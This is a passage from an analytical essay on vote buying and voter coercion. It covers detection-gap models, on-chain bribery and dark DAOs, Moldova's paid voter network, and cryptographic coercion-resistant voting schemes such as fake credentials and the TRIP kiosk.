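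Predicting votes can also help when records only partly match voters to ballots. Suppose the records narrow two voters down to two ballots, and a party has bribed the first voter to choose candidate A. If the party is confident that the second voter chose B, it can infer that the first voter obeyed if there is one ballot for each candidate, and cheated if both are for B. The detection gap for the first voter equals the accuracy of the party's guess about the second. A 90 per cent accurate profile of the second voter therefore gives a gap of 0.9 for the first, even though it is useless for checking whether the second voter complied with a bribe.

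The same thing happens on a larger scale, though much more weakly. A party could forecast a precinct's result from profiles and pay bribed voters only if its total beats the forecast by enough. One person's vote then affects the payment only when everyone else's votes leave the party exactly one short of its target. With 100 other voters, each predicted with 90 per cent accuracy and independent errors, the chance of this is at most about 0.13. If the party had no profiles and treated each voter as a coin toss, the chance would be at most 0.08. Even with profiles, a $20 bribe could therefore secure compliance only from people who value voting sincerely at less than about $2.60. Errors are not independent in practice, because a late scandal moves many voters in the same direction, and this would lower the figure further.

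A profile that keeps updating could in principle pick up a change of allegiance after the election, for example by inferring opinions from what people write. But a voter can write one thing and vote another, and a $20 bribe is a reason to do so. The exception is a voter who believes that the software can see the ballot, as with the rumour about Big Johnny. A party that shows someone an uncannily accurate profile may easily create that belief.

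An employer or government could also punish people based on their profile, regardless of whether it predicts their vote correctly. People who expected this would have no reason to vote differently, but would have good reason to be careful about whom they follow online, which meetings they attend and what they give money to.

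## Paying and punishing without courts

A party that has matched a ballot to a voter, or holds a video of the voter casting it, still has to pay or punish that voter accordingly. Some voters who take money feel obliged to vote as paid, but everyone else needs a reason to believe the party will do what it said, and no court will enforce the bargain.

### Why a voter would trust a buyer

In the compliance condition, (q − f)L ≥ v, a dishonest buyer raises f, the chance that a voter who complies goes unpaid. Suppose a party promises $20 after the election and checks every vote perfectly, but voters expect it to pay only 60 per cent of those who vote as agreed. Then q is 1, f is 0.4 and the detection gap is 0.6. If voters expect the party to pay nobody, the gap is zero and the party buys no votes even with perfect monitoring. AI review of recordings can raise q, but it can't make the party pay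 what it promised.

Paying in advance solves that problem but lets the voter keep the money and vote freely. A party can compromise by paying $10 before the vote and $10 after. The voter then has only $10 to lose by cheating, so the gap needed to sway someone who values sincere voting at $5 rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

Repeated dealing gives the party a reason to pay. Suppose a vote is worth w to the party, the bribe is b, and a cheated voter never deals with the party again. Cheating saves b now and costs w − b at every later election. If the party values a gain at the next election at a fraction δ of the same gain today, paying is worthwhile when

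δ(w − b)/(1 − δ) ≥ b

If a party promises to pay a $20 bribe after the vote and its discount factor δ is 0.8, the vote has to be worth at least $25 to the party for it to keep that promise. A party that expects a ban or a collapse before the next election has a δ near zero, so its voters have reason to ask for cash before they vote.

Unlike a vote buyer, a coercer doesn't need voters to trust a promise of payment. Threats are also cheaper when they work. A party that buys 1,000 votes at $20 owes $20,000, while an employer who frightens 1,000 workers into obeying owes them nothing. The employer bears a cost only when a worker disobeys and has to be replaced. Workers might therefore doubt that the employer would dismiss a good employee over a vote. But an ordinary employment contract already gives the employer the power to dismiss, and the employer can give some other reason for using it.

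### Programs that pay for votes

Software can replace trust when the vote is a digital record that a program can read. Many decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) vote this way. These groups run shared funds through programs on a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers. Members usually get votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own, and anyone can look up how they voted.

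Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), by Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels, gives three reasons why ordinary vote markets tend to fail. Buying votes is usually a crime, a secret ballot hides cheating, and the seller can't be sure of being paid. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, removes the last two obstacles. Token holders deposit their tokens in the contract, which votes as the buyer wants and then returns the tokens with the bribe. The buyer deposits the bribe beforehand, where sellers can see it. Daian and colleagues wrote a working contract of this kind for CarbonVote, a poll that weighted votes by holdings of the cryptocurrency Ether.

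If the contract works as written, q is 1 and f is 0, even between strangers. But its payments are public, so everyone can see roughly how many votes it has bought. A "dark DAO" hides the payments with trusted hardware, a chip that can prove to a distant computer which program it is running. The seller installs a wallet that allows ordinary spending but will not sign a vote against the buyer's instructions. The buyer runs a program that the seller can verify will pay. Neither side needs to know how many people have joined, and the program can wait until it controls enough tokens, so a failed attempt may leave no trace. A saboteur could also run one in support of an opponent to discredit the opponent's victory.

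In 2018 this faced practical obstacles. Intel, whose chips were the obvious choice, would have had to license the software, and flaws in the chips could have exposed it. *Liquefaction* (2024) describes a working wallet in which a program controls what a key may sign. It argues that dark DAOs effectively break the existing designs for coercion-resistant voting, all of which were developed without this risk in mind.

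Much vote buying in DAOs needs no such secrecy. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes Paladin Lending, a service that lets people pay for voting power without buying the tokens or putting up collateral. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues report in *B-Privacy* that the vote-buying market around Curve, a financial protocol, is worth more than $250 million, and that a service called LobbyFi controls 8 to 14 per cent of the votes on major proposals at Arbitrum, another large blockchain project.

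### Measuring secrecy by the price of a bribe

Making DAO ballots secret would not be enough to stop a vote buyer, because exact totals can reveal how individual members voted. Suppose three members hold 3.5, 2 and 1 tokens, and the result is 4.5 for yes and 2 for no. The members with 3.5 and 1 must have voted yes, because no other split gives those totals. Large holders ("whales") are easier to expose, since anyone with more tokens than the "no" total must have voted yes.

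Breckenridge and colleagues tested whether secret votes can be worked out from the totals and the voters' token holdings, using 3,844 past proposals at 31 DAOs. The individual votes on these proposals were in fact public, so the researchers could check their answers. They identified at least one voter's choice in 81 per cent of the proposals and every choice in 29 per cent. Where 45 or fewer people voted, they recovered every choice in 791 of 878 cases. The only obstacle in the other 87 was that members with identical holdings had voted differently.

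They then defined a measure called B-privacy. It is the smallest total a buyer must offer in bribes to win with a chosen probability, given what the organisers publish. In their model, a voter sides with the buyer when

αb ≥ ΔU

Here b is the bribe, U is how much the voter cares about the outcome, and Δ is how much one vote changes the chance of that outcome. α is the chance of being paid after obeying minus the chance after disobeying. This is the compliance condition again, with α as the detection gap, b as L, and ΔU as v. The less the published result reveals, the smaller α is and the larger the bribe has to be.

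The proposed remedy is to publish the true winner but add random noise to the totals. Noise that usually stayed within 10 per cent of the total voting weight made bribery 3.5 times as expensive on average, across 2,503 proposals at 27 DAOs. The paper's summary gives exact totals as the baseline, but the paper describes experiments that start from publishing every individual vote, so the gain over exact totals may be smaller.

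The gains were also uneven. Noise helped most in four DAOs where, on average, more than ten members would have had to switch sides to change a result. Elsewhere a few whales usually decided the outcome, and noise does little to hide them. Buyers would concentrate on whales anyway. In one proposal with 556 voters, the cheapest strategy the researchers found bribed only 16 of them, even with every vote public. The model assumes that voters care only about the outcome and the bribe, and the researchers had to guess voters' preferences from how they had voted.

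Little of this carries over to paper elections, because each person's vote counts the same. If three people vote and the result is two to one, any of the three could be the dissenter. Paying according to a precinct's total works poorly even with 100 other voters. With 1,000 evenly divided ones, the detection gap is at most about 0.025, so it would take about $200 to move someone who values sincere voting at $5. Adding noise to the totals would do little to protect those voters, and it would stop people from checking a result by adding up the precincts. Tiny or unanimous precincts are the exception, but officials can merge their totals with those of other precincts.

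A dark DAO also depends on a program that can cast or read the vote, and a program can do neither with a paper ballot in a box. The nearest equivalent would be a program that holds the bribe and releases it once an AI model accepts a video of the ballot, so the voter would not have to trust a broker. This scheme is conjectural, and the payment would be only as reliable as the model's judgement of possibly forged footage. Online elections in which voters keep their own keys are more exposed, since a program could control the key.

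### Moldova's paid network

The largest documented vote-buying scheme with digital payments relied on bank transfers and brokers. On 20 October 2024, Moldova held a presidential election and a referendum on writing the goal of joining the European Union into its constitution. Police accused a network led by Ilan Shor, a businessman who had fled to Russia after a conviction over a billion-dollar bank fraud, of buying votes against the pro-European president, Maia Sandu, and against the referendum.

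According to DW's *Moldovan Police explain how Russia meddled in recent polls* (2024), police said that about 138,000 Moldovans had accounts at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under Western sanctions. They counted 1.4 million transactions since April, worth about $39 million. Voters received around €100 per vote. Hundreds of local coordinators checked whether people had voted as promised, and voters could prove how they had voted by photographing the ballot in the booth. RFE/RL noted at the time that investigators had released no direct evidence of vote buying.

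Two reporters from the newspaper Ziarul de Gardă had meanwhile joined the network under false names, with hidden cameras. The newspaper's *Serving Moscow* describes how one of them, Măriuța Nistor, registered through a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, which asked for a photograph of her identity card and a video selfie. The card was forged, but the bank opened an account anyway. She received 15,000 roubles (about €140) in August and another 15,000 on 4 October. Both payments were wages for attending rallies and handing out leaflets, and they came before the vote, so they could not depend on her ballot.

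Monthly wages suit a buyer who needs to build trust with the people being paid. A bribe promised for the next election is a weak incentive because elections are years apart. Someone on a monthly wage can lose the next payment within weeks and quickly learns whether the buyer pays. Protesters told Nistor that they would stop coming if the money stopped.

The wages also show why the organisers wanted digital payments. Nistor's local boss, Raisa, complained that a superior had collected money in Moscow for 33 people when the village group had only about 15. Paying members directly should have ended that kind of theft. But Moldova's security service had ordered mobile operators to block the bank's app, and members wanted cash, so an intermediary converted the money. Fees reduced Nistor's 2,700 lei to 2,300, and Raisa kept another 1,000.

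The reporters mostly saw checks on work and turnout. Nistor had to send photographs of herself handing out leaflets. The second reporter, Natalia Zaharescu, learned which candidate to support only the day before the vote. On election day her boss demanded to know how many of her recruits had voted by 3.45 pm, according to the account published by the European Press Prize. An observer was also supposed to report turnout every three hours. None of these accounts mentions AI reviewing ballots.

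Nobody knows how many votes the money changed. Sandu won, and the referendum passed narrowly. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia spends nearly $220 million to rig Moldova's election, EU referendum* reports that in 2025 the prime minister put Russian spending on the election and referendum at nearly €200 million. At €100 each, that would buy two million votes, more than people cast inside the country. So the figure must include a great deal of spending on things other than votes, or be too high.

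Before the parliamentary elections of 2025, the network moved to an app called Taito, opened through Telegram. Moldova Live's *Shor's New Vote-Buying Scheme* reports that activists signed digital contracts to attend every rally and had to confirm in the app that they would obey the leadership. This confirmation does not show how anyone voted. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army (II)* found online propagandists earning 600 to 3,000 lei a month, paid through the Russian bank, Moldovan bank cards or cryptocurrency. Some people recruited through Taito never got the large payments they were promised, according to UNN's *Pro-Russian scheme to bribe voters through an app exposed in Moldova*. That claim comes from a Ukrainian government centre, and Ukraine, at war with Russia, had an interest in discouraging recruits.

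### Thousands of witnesses

A scheme of this size is very hard to hide. If each participant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to the police or a newspaper, and they decide independently, a group of 20 has a 98 per cent chance of staying secret. The chance falls to 37 per cent for 1,000 people and about 1 in 20,000 for 10,000. The Moldovan network recruited two journalists. Global Voices reports that in an earlier case a former judge got onto a list of vote sellers, took 200 lei for his vote and handed the money to the police as evidence.

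Payments leave records too, and investigators can use the same tools as a vote buyer. Software that can review thousands of ballot videos can also look for thousands of accounts that received similar sums in the same few weeks. Cryptocurrency doesn't necessarily prevent this. The analysis company Elliptic linked $8 billion in transfers to Shor's businesses, according to UNITED24 Media, and some of the money went into an app that paid Moldovan activists. But investigators need cooperation. Radio Moldova's *Russia's 'vote-buying' attempts in Moldova evolve with new app* reports that Telegram and Taito ignored police requests to stop the transfers in 2025.

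Discovery also came too late to prevent the payments. Police told DW that they had learned important technical details only days before the 2024 vote, a claim that DW says some people doubt. But the security service had blocked the bank's app by late August. On 3 October police announced that more than 130,000 people had received money, and Nistor's second payment arrived the next day.

Few participants have faced a penalty. By 25 October 2024 police had fined about 500 people, or 1 in 276 of the account holders. At that rate, a fine would have to be about €27,600 for the expected penalty to equal a €100 bribe. Promo-LEX (2025), a Moldovan election-monitoring group, also found few sanctions relative to the scale that the authorities reported. Punishing sellers can also deter witnesses, because a voter who reports a bribe may be admitting an offence. A law that spared people who came forward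 would deter fewer of them.

The organisers' punishment seems light for a scheme of this size. In July 2026 a court gave Raisa and two associates suspended sentences, which prosecutors will appeal (Sereteanu 2026, *«Тетя Рая» и еще двое фигурантов дела об электоральной коррупции*). The convictions rested on the newspaper's videos and Nistor's testimony (Nistor 2026, *„Tanti Raia” și alți doi protagoniști ai investigației „În Slujba Moscovei”, condamnați*). Of 40 Shor accomplices whom Moldova has put on trial, at least 17 left the country before their convictions (Calmis, *Șor și cei 40 de complici*).

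### Coercers with little to hide

The risk of exposure protects voters less against employers than against vote buyers. A boss who threatens 20 workers makes no payments, and the only witnesses are the workers, who could lose their jobs by talking. A larger employer has more witnesses, but a dismissal looks much the same on paper whatever the reason. Investigators could compare the workers who were dismissed with those who were kept, but because of the secret ballot they could not check the votes that the employer had demanded to see.

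*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* mentions a former Israeli minister who posted a video of her husband in the polling booth, with a caption explaining that she had made him film it to prove how he voted. Whatever the couple meant by it, the prospect of publicity did not deter them. In Britain, bribed and threatened voters declared their votes in public for generations. Chile's landlords lost their hold over voters when the ballot changed, not because someone exposed them.

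Exposure works only if someone with power objects. Moldova's police were investigating a network trying to defeat the sitting president, so the government had a strong reason to publicise what they found. Where the governing party does the coercing, the police answer to the people they would have to investigate. They could then use their payment records and software to find people who take money from the opposition. A government can also punish voters through public jobs, housing or benefits, and may want them to know it.

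## Receipt-freeness and coercion resistance defined

Even a government that controls jobs and housing can punish people for their votes only if it can find out how they voted. Since the 1990s, cryptographers who design electronic elections have tried to define exactly what an election must hide from a coercer with that much power. They distinguish three properties by what the coercer can see and demand.

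| Property | What the coercer can do | An election that has this property but lacks the one below |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot secrecy | Watch the election and read whatever officials publish | An online election in which voters can reveal how their computers encrypted their votes |
| Receipt-freeness | Also ask voters for evidence of how they voted | A polling station without cameras, where anyone can see who turns up |
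| Coercion resistance | Also give orders before, during and after voting, and demand voters' secret keys | – |

### From secrecy to receipts

Ballot secrecy means that an outsider who only watches the election cannot learn how a person voted. Published totals always reveal something, so Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, call an election private if the outsider can guess votes no better than someone who sees only the totals. If every voter in a town picks the Republican, the totals reveal everyone's vote, but the election still meets the definition.

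Voters in a secret election may still be able to prove how they voted. Many online schemes post every encrypted ballot on a public board so voters can check that theirs arrived. *Secrecy and Verifiability* gives an example with small numbers. The public numbers are 23, 5 and 8, and the voter's computer picks a secret random number, here 3. To vote for candidate 2, it calculates 5³ and 5² × 8³, divides each by 23 and posts the remainders, 10 and 12. Real elections use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the vote from the posted pair without the election's private key.

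But the voter can tell a buyer "candidate 2, random number 3". The buyer repeats the calculation, gets 10 and 12, and finds that pair on the board. A voter who had chosen candidate 1 would have posted 10 and 7, and no random number makes that pair fit candidate 2. The random number is therefore a receipt. Krips and Willemson note in *On practical aspects of coercion-resistant remote voting systems* that voters could obtain such a receipt from the original version of Helios, an online voting system meant for elections with little risk of coercion.

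Receipt-freeness means that voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. It is the cryptographic version of Schelling's mandatory secrecy. In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (1994), Tuinstra and Benaloh pointed out that all earlier verifiable schemes let voters take away a receipt, whereas a voting booth gives them "plausible deniability".

Tuinstra and Benaloh proposed two voting schemes intended to be receipt-free. According to Hirt and Sako (2000), the scheme run by a single authority is receipt-free but does not keep votes secret. The other scheme divides the work among several authorities, but Hirt and Sako showed that voters can construct a receipt from it.

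Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, describe receipt-freeness as a defence against passive attackers and coercion resistance as a defence against active ones. In a coercion-resistant election, voters can vote as they wish while appearing to obey a coercer who gives orders before, during and after voting. A traditional polling station without cameras is receipt-free but not coercion-resistant, because a coercer who orders someone to stay home can check whether they obeyed by watching the door or looking them up in the public voter file.

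### Attacks that need no receipt

Juels and colleagues list three attacks that work against receipt-free elections. A coercer can order a voter not to vote (forced abstention), order them to vote at random (randomisation), or demand their secret key and use it to vote (simulation).

Forced abstention works because most verifiable schemes check voters' identities publicly, so that anyone can confirm that only eligible people voted. A coercer can use the same information to see who disobeyed an order not to vote. To resist this attack, a scheme has to let people cast their ballots anonymously.

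Randomisation attacks work against voting schemes that show each voter the encrypted options in a shuffled order known only to that voter. The coercer orders the voter to choose whichever option comes first, and the public board shows whether the voter obeyed. Suppose 1,000 voters obey in a district that favours the Democrats by 70 to 30. The Democrats would normally lead by 400 votes among them, but their expected lead is now zero. Keeping the same 1,000 people at home would reduce the Democrats' lead by the same amount on average, but randomisation leaves turnout looking normal.

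Simulation is worth attempting only if the coercer can tell that the key is genuine. In earlier schemes the coercer could easily check, because the secret key had to match a public one. Juels and colleagues propose a fake credential, a voting key that looks real to a coercer but whose votes officials silently leave out of the count. The voter hands over the fake key and votes with the real one.

Published results can also serve as a receipt. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes from their model because a coercer could order each voter to write in a different random string of letters and then look for the strings in the results. Finding a voter's string would prove that the voter obeyed and wasted the vote instead of voting for a candidate.

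A similar trick should work with ordinary paper ballots wherever officials publish complete cast-vote records, as Georgia has done. A coercer could dictate the vote for governor together with an odd combination of choices in 20 minor contests. With two candidates in each contest, there are more than a million possible combinations, so a record with the dictated one almost certainly belongs to the coerced voter, and it shows that person's choice for governor. The coercer doesn't need a camera or the order in which people voted. A spreadsheet would be enough to assign and look up thousands of these combinations.

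### A number for coercion resistance

Juels and colleagues define coercion resistance with a game. A coin toss that the coercer cannot see decides what the voter does. On heads, the voter hands over the real key and does not vote. On tails, the voter hands over a fake key and votes freely. The coercer can cast ballots with the key and read everything that officials publish, and then has to guess how the coin landed. A scheme is coercion-resistant if this coercer does at most negligibly better than an imaginary one who learns only the vote totals.

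A scheme can meet the definition and still leave people open to coercion, because the vote totals can reveal what a person did. If a coercer has ordered one person to abstain and knows that the other hundred voters will all vote, a total of 101 proves that the person disobeyed.

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, in *Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance*, use a definition that produces a number instead of a pass or a fail. It counts what the totals reveal as well as any leak from the scheme itself. The definition has five ingredients:

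- c is the coercer's method, which ends by accepting or rejecting the voter's behaviour.
- e is everyone else in the election, meaning the other voters and the officials.
- dum is the "dummy strategy" of passing every message on to the coercer and doing exactly as told.
- γ is the voter's own goal, such as voting for candidate A.
- ṽ is a counter-strategy, a way of pursuing γ while appearing to obey.

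An election is δ-coercion-resistant for the goal γ if there is a counter-strategy ṽ that meets two conditions, whatever method c the coercer uses:

Pr[(c ‖ ṽ ‖ e) → γ] ≈ 1

Pr[(c ‖ dum ‖ e) → accept] − Pr[(c ‖ ṽ ‖ e) → accept] ≤ δ

The symbol ‖ means that the parties take part in the same election. The two conditions mean that a voter who uses the counter-strategy almost certainly achieves the goal, and that the coercer is at most δ more likely to accept a voter who obeys than one who uses the counter-strategy. Both conditions allow a tiny error that shrinks as the cryptographic keys get longer. The same counter-strategy has to work against every method, so the voter doesn't need to guess how the coercer will check.

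Küsters and colleagues illustrate δ with a coercer who pays $100 for behaviour that passes the check. If δ is 0.8, obeying raises the voter's chance of being paid by up to 80 percentage points.

This has the same structure as the compliance condition, (q − f)L ≥ v. The link is a derivation from the definition, not a result in their paper. Suppose the coercer punishes the voter whenever the method ends in rejection. Then

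f = 1 − Pr[accept after obeying]

q = 1 − Pr[accept after the counter-strategy]

and subtracting gives

q − f = Pr[accept after obeying] − Pr[accept after the counter-strategy] ≤ δ

If δ is the smallest value for which the definition holds, it is the largest detection gap a coercer can obtain against a voter who resists as well as possible, so coercion requires δL ≥ v. Scaling the punishment to the level of suspicion does not help the coercer, because the voter's expected loss from resisting still exceeds that from obeying by at most δL. This limit applies to the true gap, so a voter who believes the rumour about Big Johnny may obey even when δ is close to zero.

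A value of δ also means little without the voter's goal. Küsters and colleagues analyse some schemes for a voter whose goal is to vote for A whenever the coercer orders them to vote for a candidate. A polling station can have a small δ for that goal and still offer no protection to a voter ordered to stay home.

Measuring secrecy and coercion resistance also shows that they do not always rise and fall together. Küsters and colleagues imagine a perfect secret ballot after which about half of the voters, chosen at random, publish how they voted. Secrecy is poor, but coerced voters are nearly as safe as before because they can publish a false vote. The opposite can happen when uncoerced voters all fill in their ballots in the same way. Their ballots then reveal less about them, but a coercer can order someone to fill in a ballot in a valid but unusual way and will know that person disobeyed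 if no such ballot appears.

Definitions of this kind have proved hard to get right. Haines and Smyth (2019), in *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance*, examined four and found only one suitable, which they say requires burdensome combinatorial analysis. That description fits δ, because finding it can require calculating the probability of every possible result after obedience and after resistance. A scheme can also have a weakness despite a proof. Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2024), in *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, found one in the scheme of Juels and colleagues, in the step where officials remove the ballots that should not count.

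### What the totals alone give away

Suppose everyone votes and officials publish only the totals for two candidates, A and B. A coercer orders a voter who prefers A to choose B. Each other voter independently picks B with probability 0.1, and the coercer knows this. The coercer's best method is to treat the voter as having obeyed if B receives at least some number of votes, k.

Let X be the number of other voters who pick B. B receives X + 1 votes if the voter obeys and X if not, so the detection gap is

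Pr[X + 1 ≥ k] − Pr[X ≥ k] = Pr[X = k − 1]

The coercer gets the largest gap by setting k one above the most likely value of X. With ten other voters, X is most likely to be 1, so the coercer should accept if B gets at least two votes. A voter who obeys then passes with probability 0.651, and one who disobeys passes with probability 0.264. The difference is 0.387, the chance that exactly one of the ten others picks B (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹).

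| Other voters | Largest detection gap (δ) | Loss needed when v = $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | $13 |
| 100 | 0.132 | $38 |
| 1,000 | 0.042 | $119 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | $376 |

A $20 bribe is therefore enough with ten other voters but not with a hundred. The gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so a hundred times as many voters make it only ten times smaller. Küsters and colleagues note that officials often publish results for each polling station, with just a few hundred voters each. A coercer who knows where someone votes can use that station's totals instead of the city's.

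A threat to a $10,000 job satisfies the inequality in every row. Even with 10,000 other voters, the expected loss from disobeying is about $133. But to carry out this threat, an employer would have to sack 49.5 per cent of the workers who obeyed and 50.8 per cent of those who did not. The threat is absurd because of what these sackings would cost the employer, which the compliance condition leaves out.

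The coercer gets a much larger gap by ordering a vote that hardly anyone else will cast. If each of 100 other voters picks a fringe candidate with probability 1 in 10,000, the gap is 0.99. This is why a random write-in string works so well as a receipt. More generally, according to Juels and colleagues, the less a coercer can predict about everyone else's votes, the better those votes hide the coerced one, and officials or anyone else can add to the uncertainty by casting blank or invalid ballots.

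These gaps are the smallest possible in any election that publishes exact totals, and a good scheme can match them. In a separate paper, Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2012) proved that a cryptographic scheme called Bingo Voting is as coercion-resistant as an ideal election.

### The moment nobody observes

These small gaps depend on the coercer not seeing the voter vote. Receipt-free and coercion-resistant schemes therefore rely on an untappable channel, a moment of communication between voter and election authority that no coercer can observe or record. A private voting booth provides one. Encryption cannot replace this channel, because a coercer can order the voter to hand over the key or the random number.

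Successive voting schemes have required less of this channel. Tuinstra and Benaloh relied on a booth in which voters and the authorities could communicate secretly. Hirt and Sako needed only a secret one-way channel from the authorities to each voter. The scheme by Juels and colleagues requires an untappable channel only at registration, when the voter receives the real key in person or by post. To cast a ballot, the voter needs only an anonymous channel, so a coercer can see that a ballot has arrived but not whose it is.

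Even a one-way channel is difficult to build. Krips and Willemson discuss a scheme in which voters receive a secret value and can show a coercer a false one. If the genuine value comes by email, a coercer can recognise it by the sender's address. If it comes on paper, a voter forging the letter at home has to match its paper and print quality, and most modern colour laser printers add tiny dots that can identify the machine. They add that a vote buyer can tolerate some cheating, so a channel that only a few skilled voters can use to deceive the buyer would not deter vote buying.

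Benaloh's argument about video implies that no scheme, however clever, can work without an unobserved moment, and the two conditions in the definition of δ show why. Suppose the coercer sees everything the voter receives, does and knows from registration until the polls close. If the counter-strategy departs from the orders at any point, the coercer sees it and rejects the voter, so δ is 1. If it never departs from them, the voter has obeyed and not achieved the goal. At δ = 1 the compliance condition becomes L ≥ v.

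The unobserved moment can come before the coercion starts. A voter who has already agreed a secret with the election authority can use it in front of the coercer, for example by typing a false PIN that looks like a real one. Qiao and colleagues prove that, in a large class of schemes including all the well-known designs, resisting coercion that may last until voting closes requires such a secret. Without it, the authority cannot reliably tell the voter's own ballot from the coercer's.

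Chaum et al. go further and assume a coercer who learns all the voter's secrets and watches the voter's dealings with the voting system. But they exempt the voter's contact with trusted helpers, called hedgehogs, from this surveillance, so their design also depends on an unobserved moment.

Constant monitoring removes the assumption that voters have an unobserved moment. Juels and colleagues explicitly assume that the coercer is somewhere else and does not continuously look over the voter's shoulder or monitor the voter's hard drive. They also assume that nobody can obtain a record of the registration afterwards, and suggest using smartcards that force voters to erase the data. The scheme's other assumptions, such as a majority of honest officials at the count, can still hold under constant monitoring. Cameras bypass the encryption by recording the vote before the computer encrypts it.

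The assumption that no record survives may be the easier one to break, because it can fail when no coercer is around. Someone who wears recording glasses all day might register in January and have an employer demand the footage in October. Registering early protects a voter only if no recording survives. Monitoring also threatens the anonymous channel. Juels and colleagues suggest public terminals in libraries and internet cafés, but a facial-recognition camera could reveal who used a terminal when a ballot arrived.

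Monitoring that is far from constant can still be enough. Let m be the chance that a coercer obtains and reviews a full record of how someone voted, and suppose the voter can't tell beforehand whether this will happen. The detection gap is 1 with the record and at most δ without it, so overall it is at most

m + (1 − m)δ

This also extends the definition and is not a published result. A coercer who has footage of every voter but can review only a tenth of it has m = 0.1. With 10,000 other voters, the gap then rises from 0.013 to 0.112, and the loss needed to sway a voter with v = $5 falls from $376 to $45. If software reviews all the footage without error, m rises to 1 and the loss needed falls to $5.

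## Voting protocols tested against constant monitoring

A coercer with a complete record of a voter's life, from registration until the polls close, defeats every protocol. Few coercers would have that much, so a more useful test assumes monitoring that starts a week before voting opens and lasts until the count. During that time, the coercer sees everything the voter does and everything on the voter's phone, but not what the voter did earlier, what the voter's friends do elsewhere, or what happens inside the election authority's computers. Nobody documented monitoring this thorough in Ekiti or Moldova, but a controlling spouse can come close to it without any software.

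Suppose the voter prefers candidate A and the coercer orders a vote for B. If the voter's ballot for A still counts, the coercer gains nothing. If the system silently discards the ballot for B and the voter can't cast another, A loses one vote, as if the coercer had paid the voter to stay home. If the ballot for B counts, the margin shifts by two votes in B's favor.

### Fake credentials

In the scheme of Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, each voter receives a secret voting key at registration, and officials publish an encrypted copy of it. To vote, the voter's computer encrypts the choice and the key and posts both anonymously. After the polls close, officials keep one ballot per key, shuffle the ballots, and test each encrypted key against the published list without decrypting either. They discard ballots whose keys match nothing on the list. A fake credential is a key that isn't on the list.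 The voting software accepts it just as it accepts a real one, so a coercer watching the voter sees an ordinary vote.

These tests are slow. Qiao and colleagues note that in the original scheme the work grows with the square of the number of ballots, so ten times as many ballots take a hundred times as much work, although later versions are faster. The scheme also relies on an honest registrar, because a dishonest one could keep the real keys and give voters fakes. Civitas, a 2008 implementation, reduces that risk by splitting each key among several registrars. A coerced voter changes the part from a registrar the coercer doesn't control, which turns the whole key into a fake.

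Voting schemes that use fake credentials require two private moments, one to receive the real credential and another to cast the real vote. A voter who registered months ago has already had the first. If a coercer then watches constantly throughout the voting period, the voter can use a fake credential to vote for candidate B, and that ballot will not be counted, but the voter has no private moment to vote for candidate A. Candidate A therefore loses one vote, and the coercer wrongly believes that candidate B has gained one.

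The voter also has to keep the real key hidden that week. It is a long random string that nobody is likely to memorise, so it has to be on paper or a device, and a coercer who finds it can cast a vote that counts. Some designs store real and fake keys on one smart card behind different PINs. A coercer can then offer to hold the card and let the voter use it only under supervision.

### A kiosk that prints real and fake credentials

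Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025), in *TRIP*, describe a way to issue credentials on paper, as part of an online voting system called Votegral. The voter registers in person, at most once every several elections, and uses a kiosk in a privacy booth. Creating a real credential takes four steps:

1. The voter scans a ticket from the check-in desk.
2. The kiosk prints a symbol and a code on a paper receipt.
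3. The voter picks an envelope with the same symbol from a pile and scans the code on it.
4. The kiosk prints two more codes, and the voter puts the receipt in the envelope.

These steps carry out a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing why. The kiosk's first code commits it to the claim that this credential is the real one. The envelope then supplies a question the kiosk couldn't have predicted, and the last codes include the answer. A kiosk making a false claim could answer correctly only if it had the question before committing itself.

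To make a fake, the voter scans an envelope first and the kiosk then prints the whole receipt. Because the kiosk already has the challenge from the envelope, it can print a commitment that matches. Real and fake receipts look alike, and a phone that checks the codes accepts both. Only the order of the steps differs, and the receipt doesn't show it. The voter marks the envelopes with a pen to remember which is which, and shows any one of them to an official on the way out.

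This lets the voter know which credential is real without being able to prove it, as receipt-freeness requires. But a few minutes of hidden-camera video would reveal the order of the steps and so identify the real credential. Merino, Colombo and colleagues therefore assume that nobody uses a recording device in the booth.

A registration booth is easier to guard than thousands of polling stations on one day, but a failure there affects every election until the credential expires. Suppose a credential is valid for ten years and five elections, and officials stop three-quarters of recordings. A coercer who orders voters to film every visit to an ordinary polling booth gets proof in an average of 1.25 elections per voter. One who orders them to film registration gets proof for either all five elections or none, which also averages 1.25. But officials can be stricter at registration because they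 have one visit to police instead of five.

A voter whose registration was filmed can register again, which cancels the old credentials. But Votegral posts each registration to a public log. If the log shows names, a coercer can look for a new entry, and the registrar's notice confirming the visit could also reveal that the voter registered again.

The system lets voters activate their real credential on a friend's device, which can protect a voter who is watched throughout the election. The friend can cast the vote for A while the coercer watches the voter use a fake credential. An extension lets voters assign their real vote to a proxy, such as a political party, and leave the booth with only fake credentials. The coercer gains nothing in either case, but voters must trust someone else with their vote, or choose a party perhaps years before they know who the candidates are.

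### Whether ordinary voters can manage them

Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, tested a prototype of the kiosk on 150 people in a suburban park in Boston. For $20, each participant watched a video, registered at the kiosk, activated a credential on a phone, cast a mock vote on a non-political question and filled in a survey. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. One group saw only real credentials. The other four also learned about fakes, and in two of these the kiosk was rigged to have the voter scan the envelope first, which made the supposedly real credential a fake. One group with a normal kiosk and one with a rigged kiosk saw a video that warned them how to spot a hacked machine.

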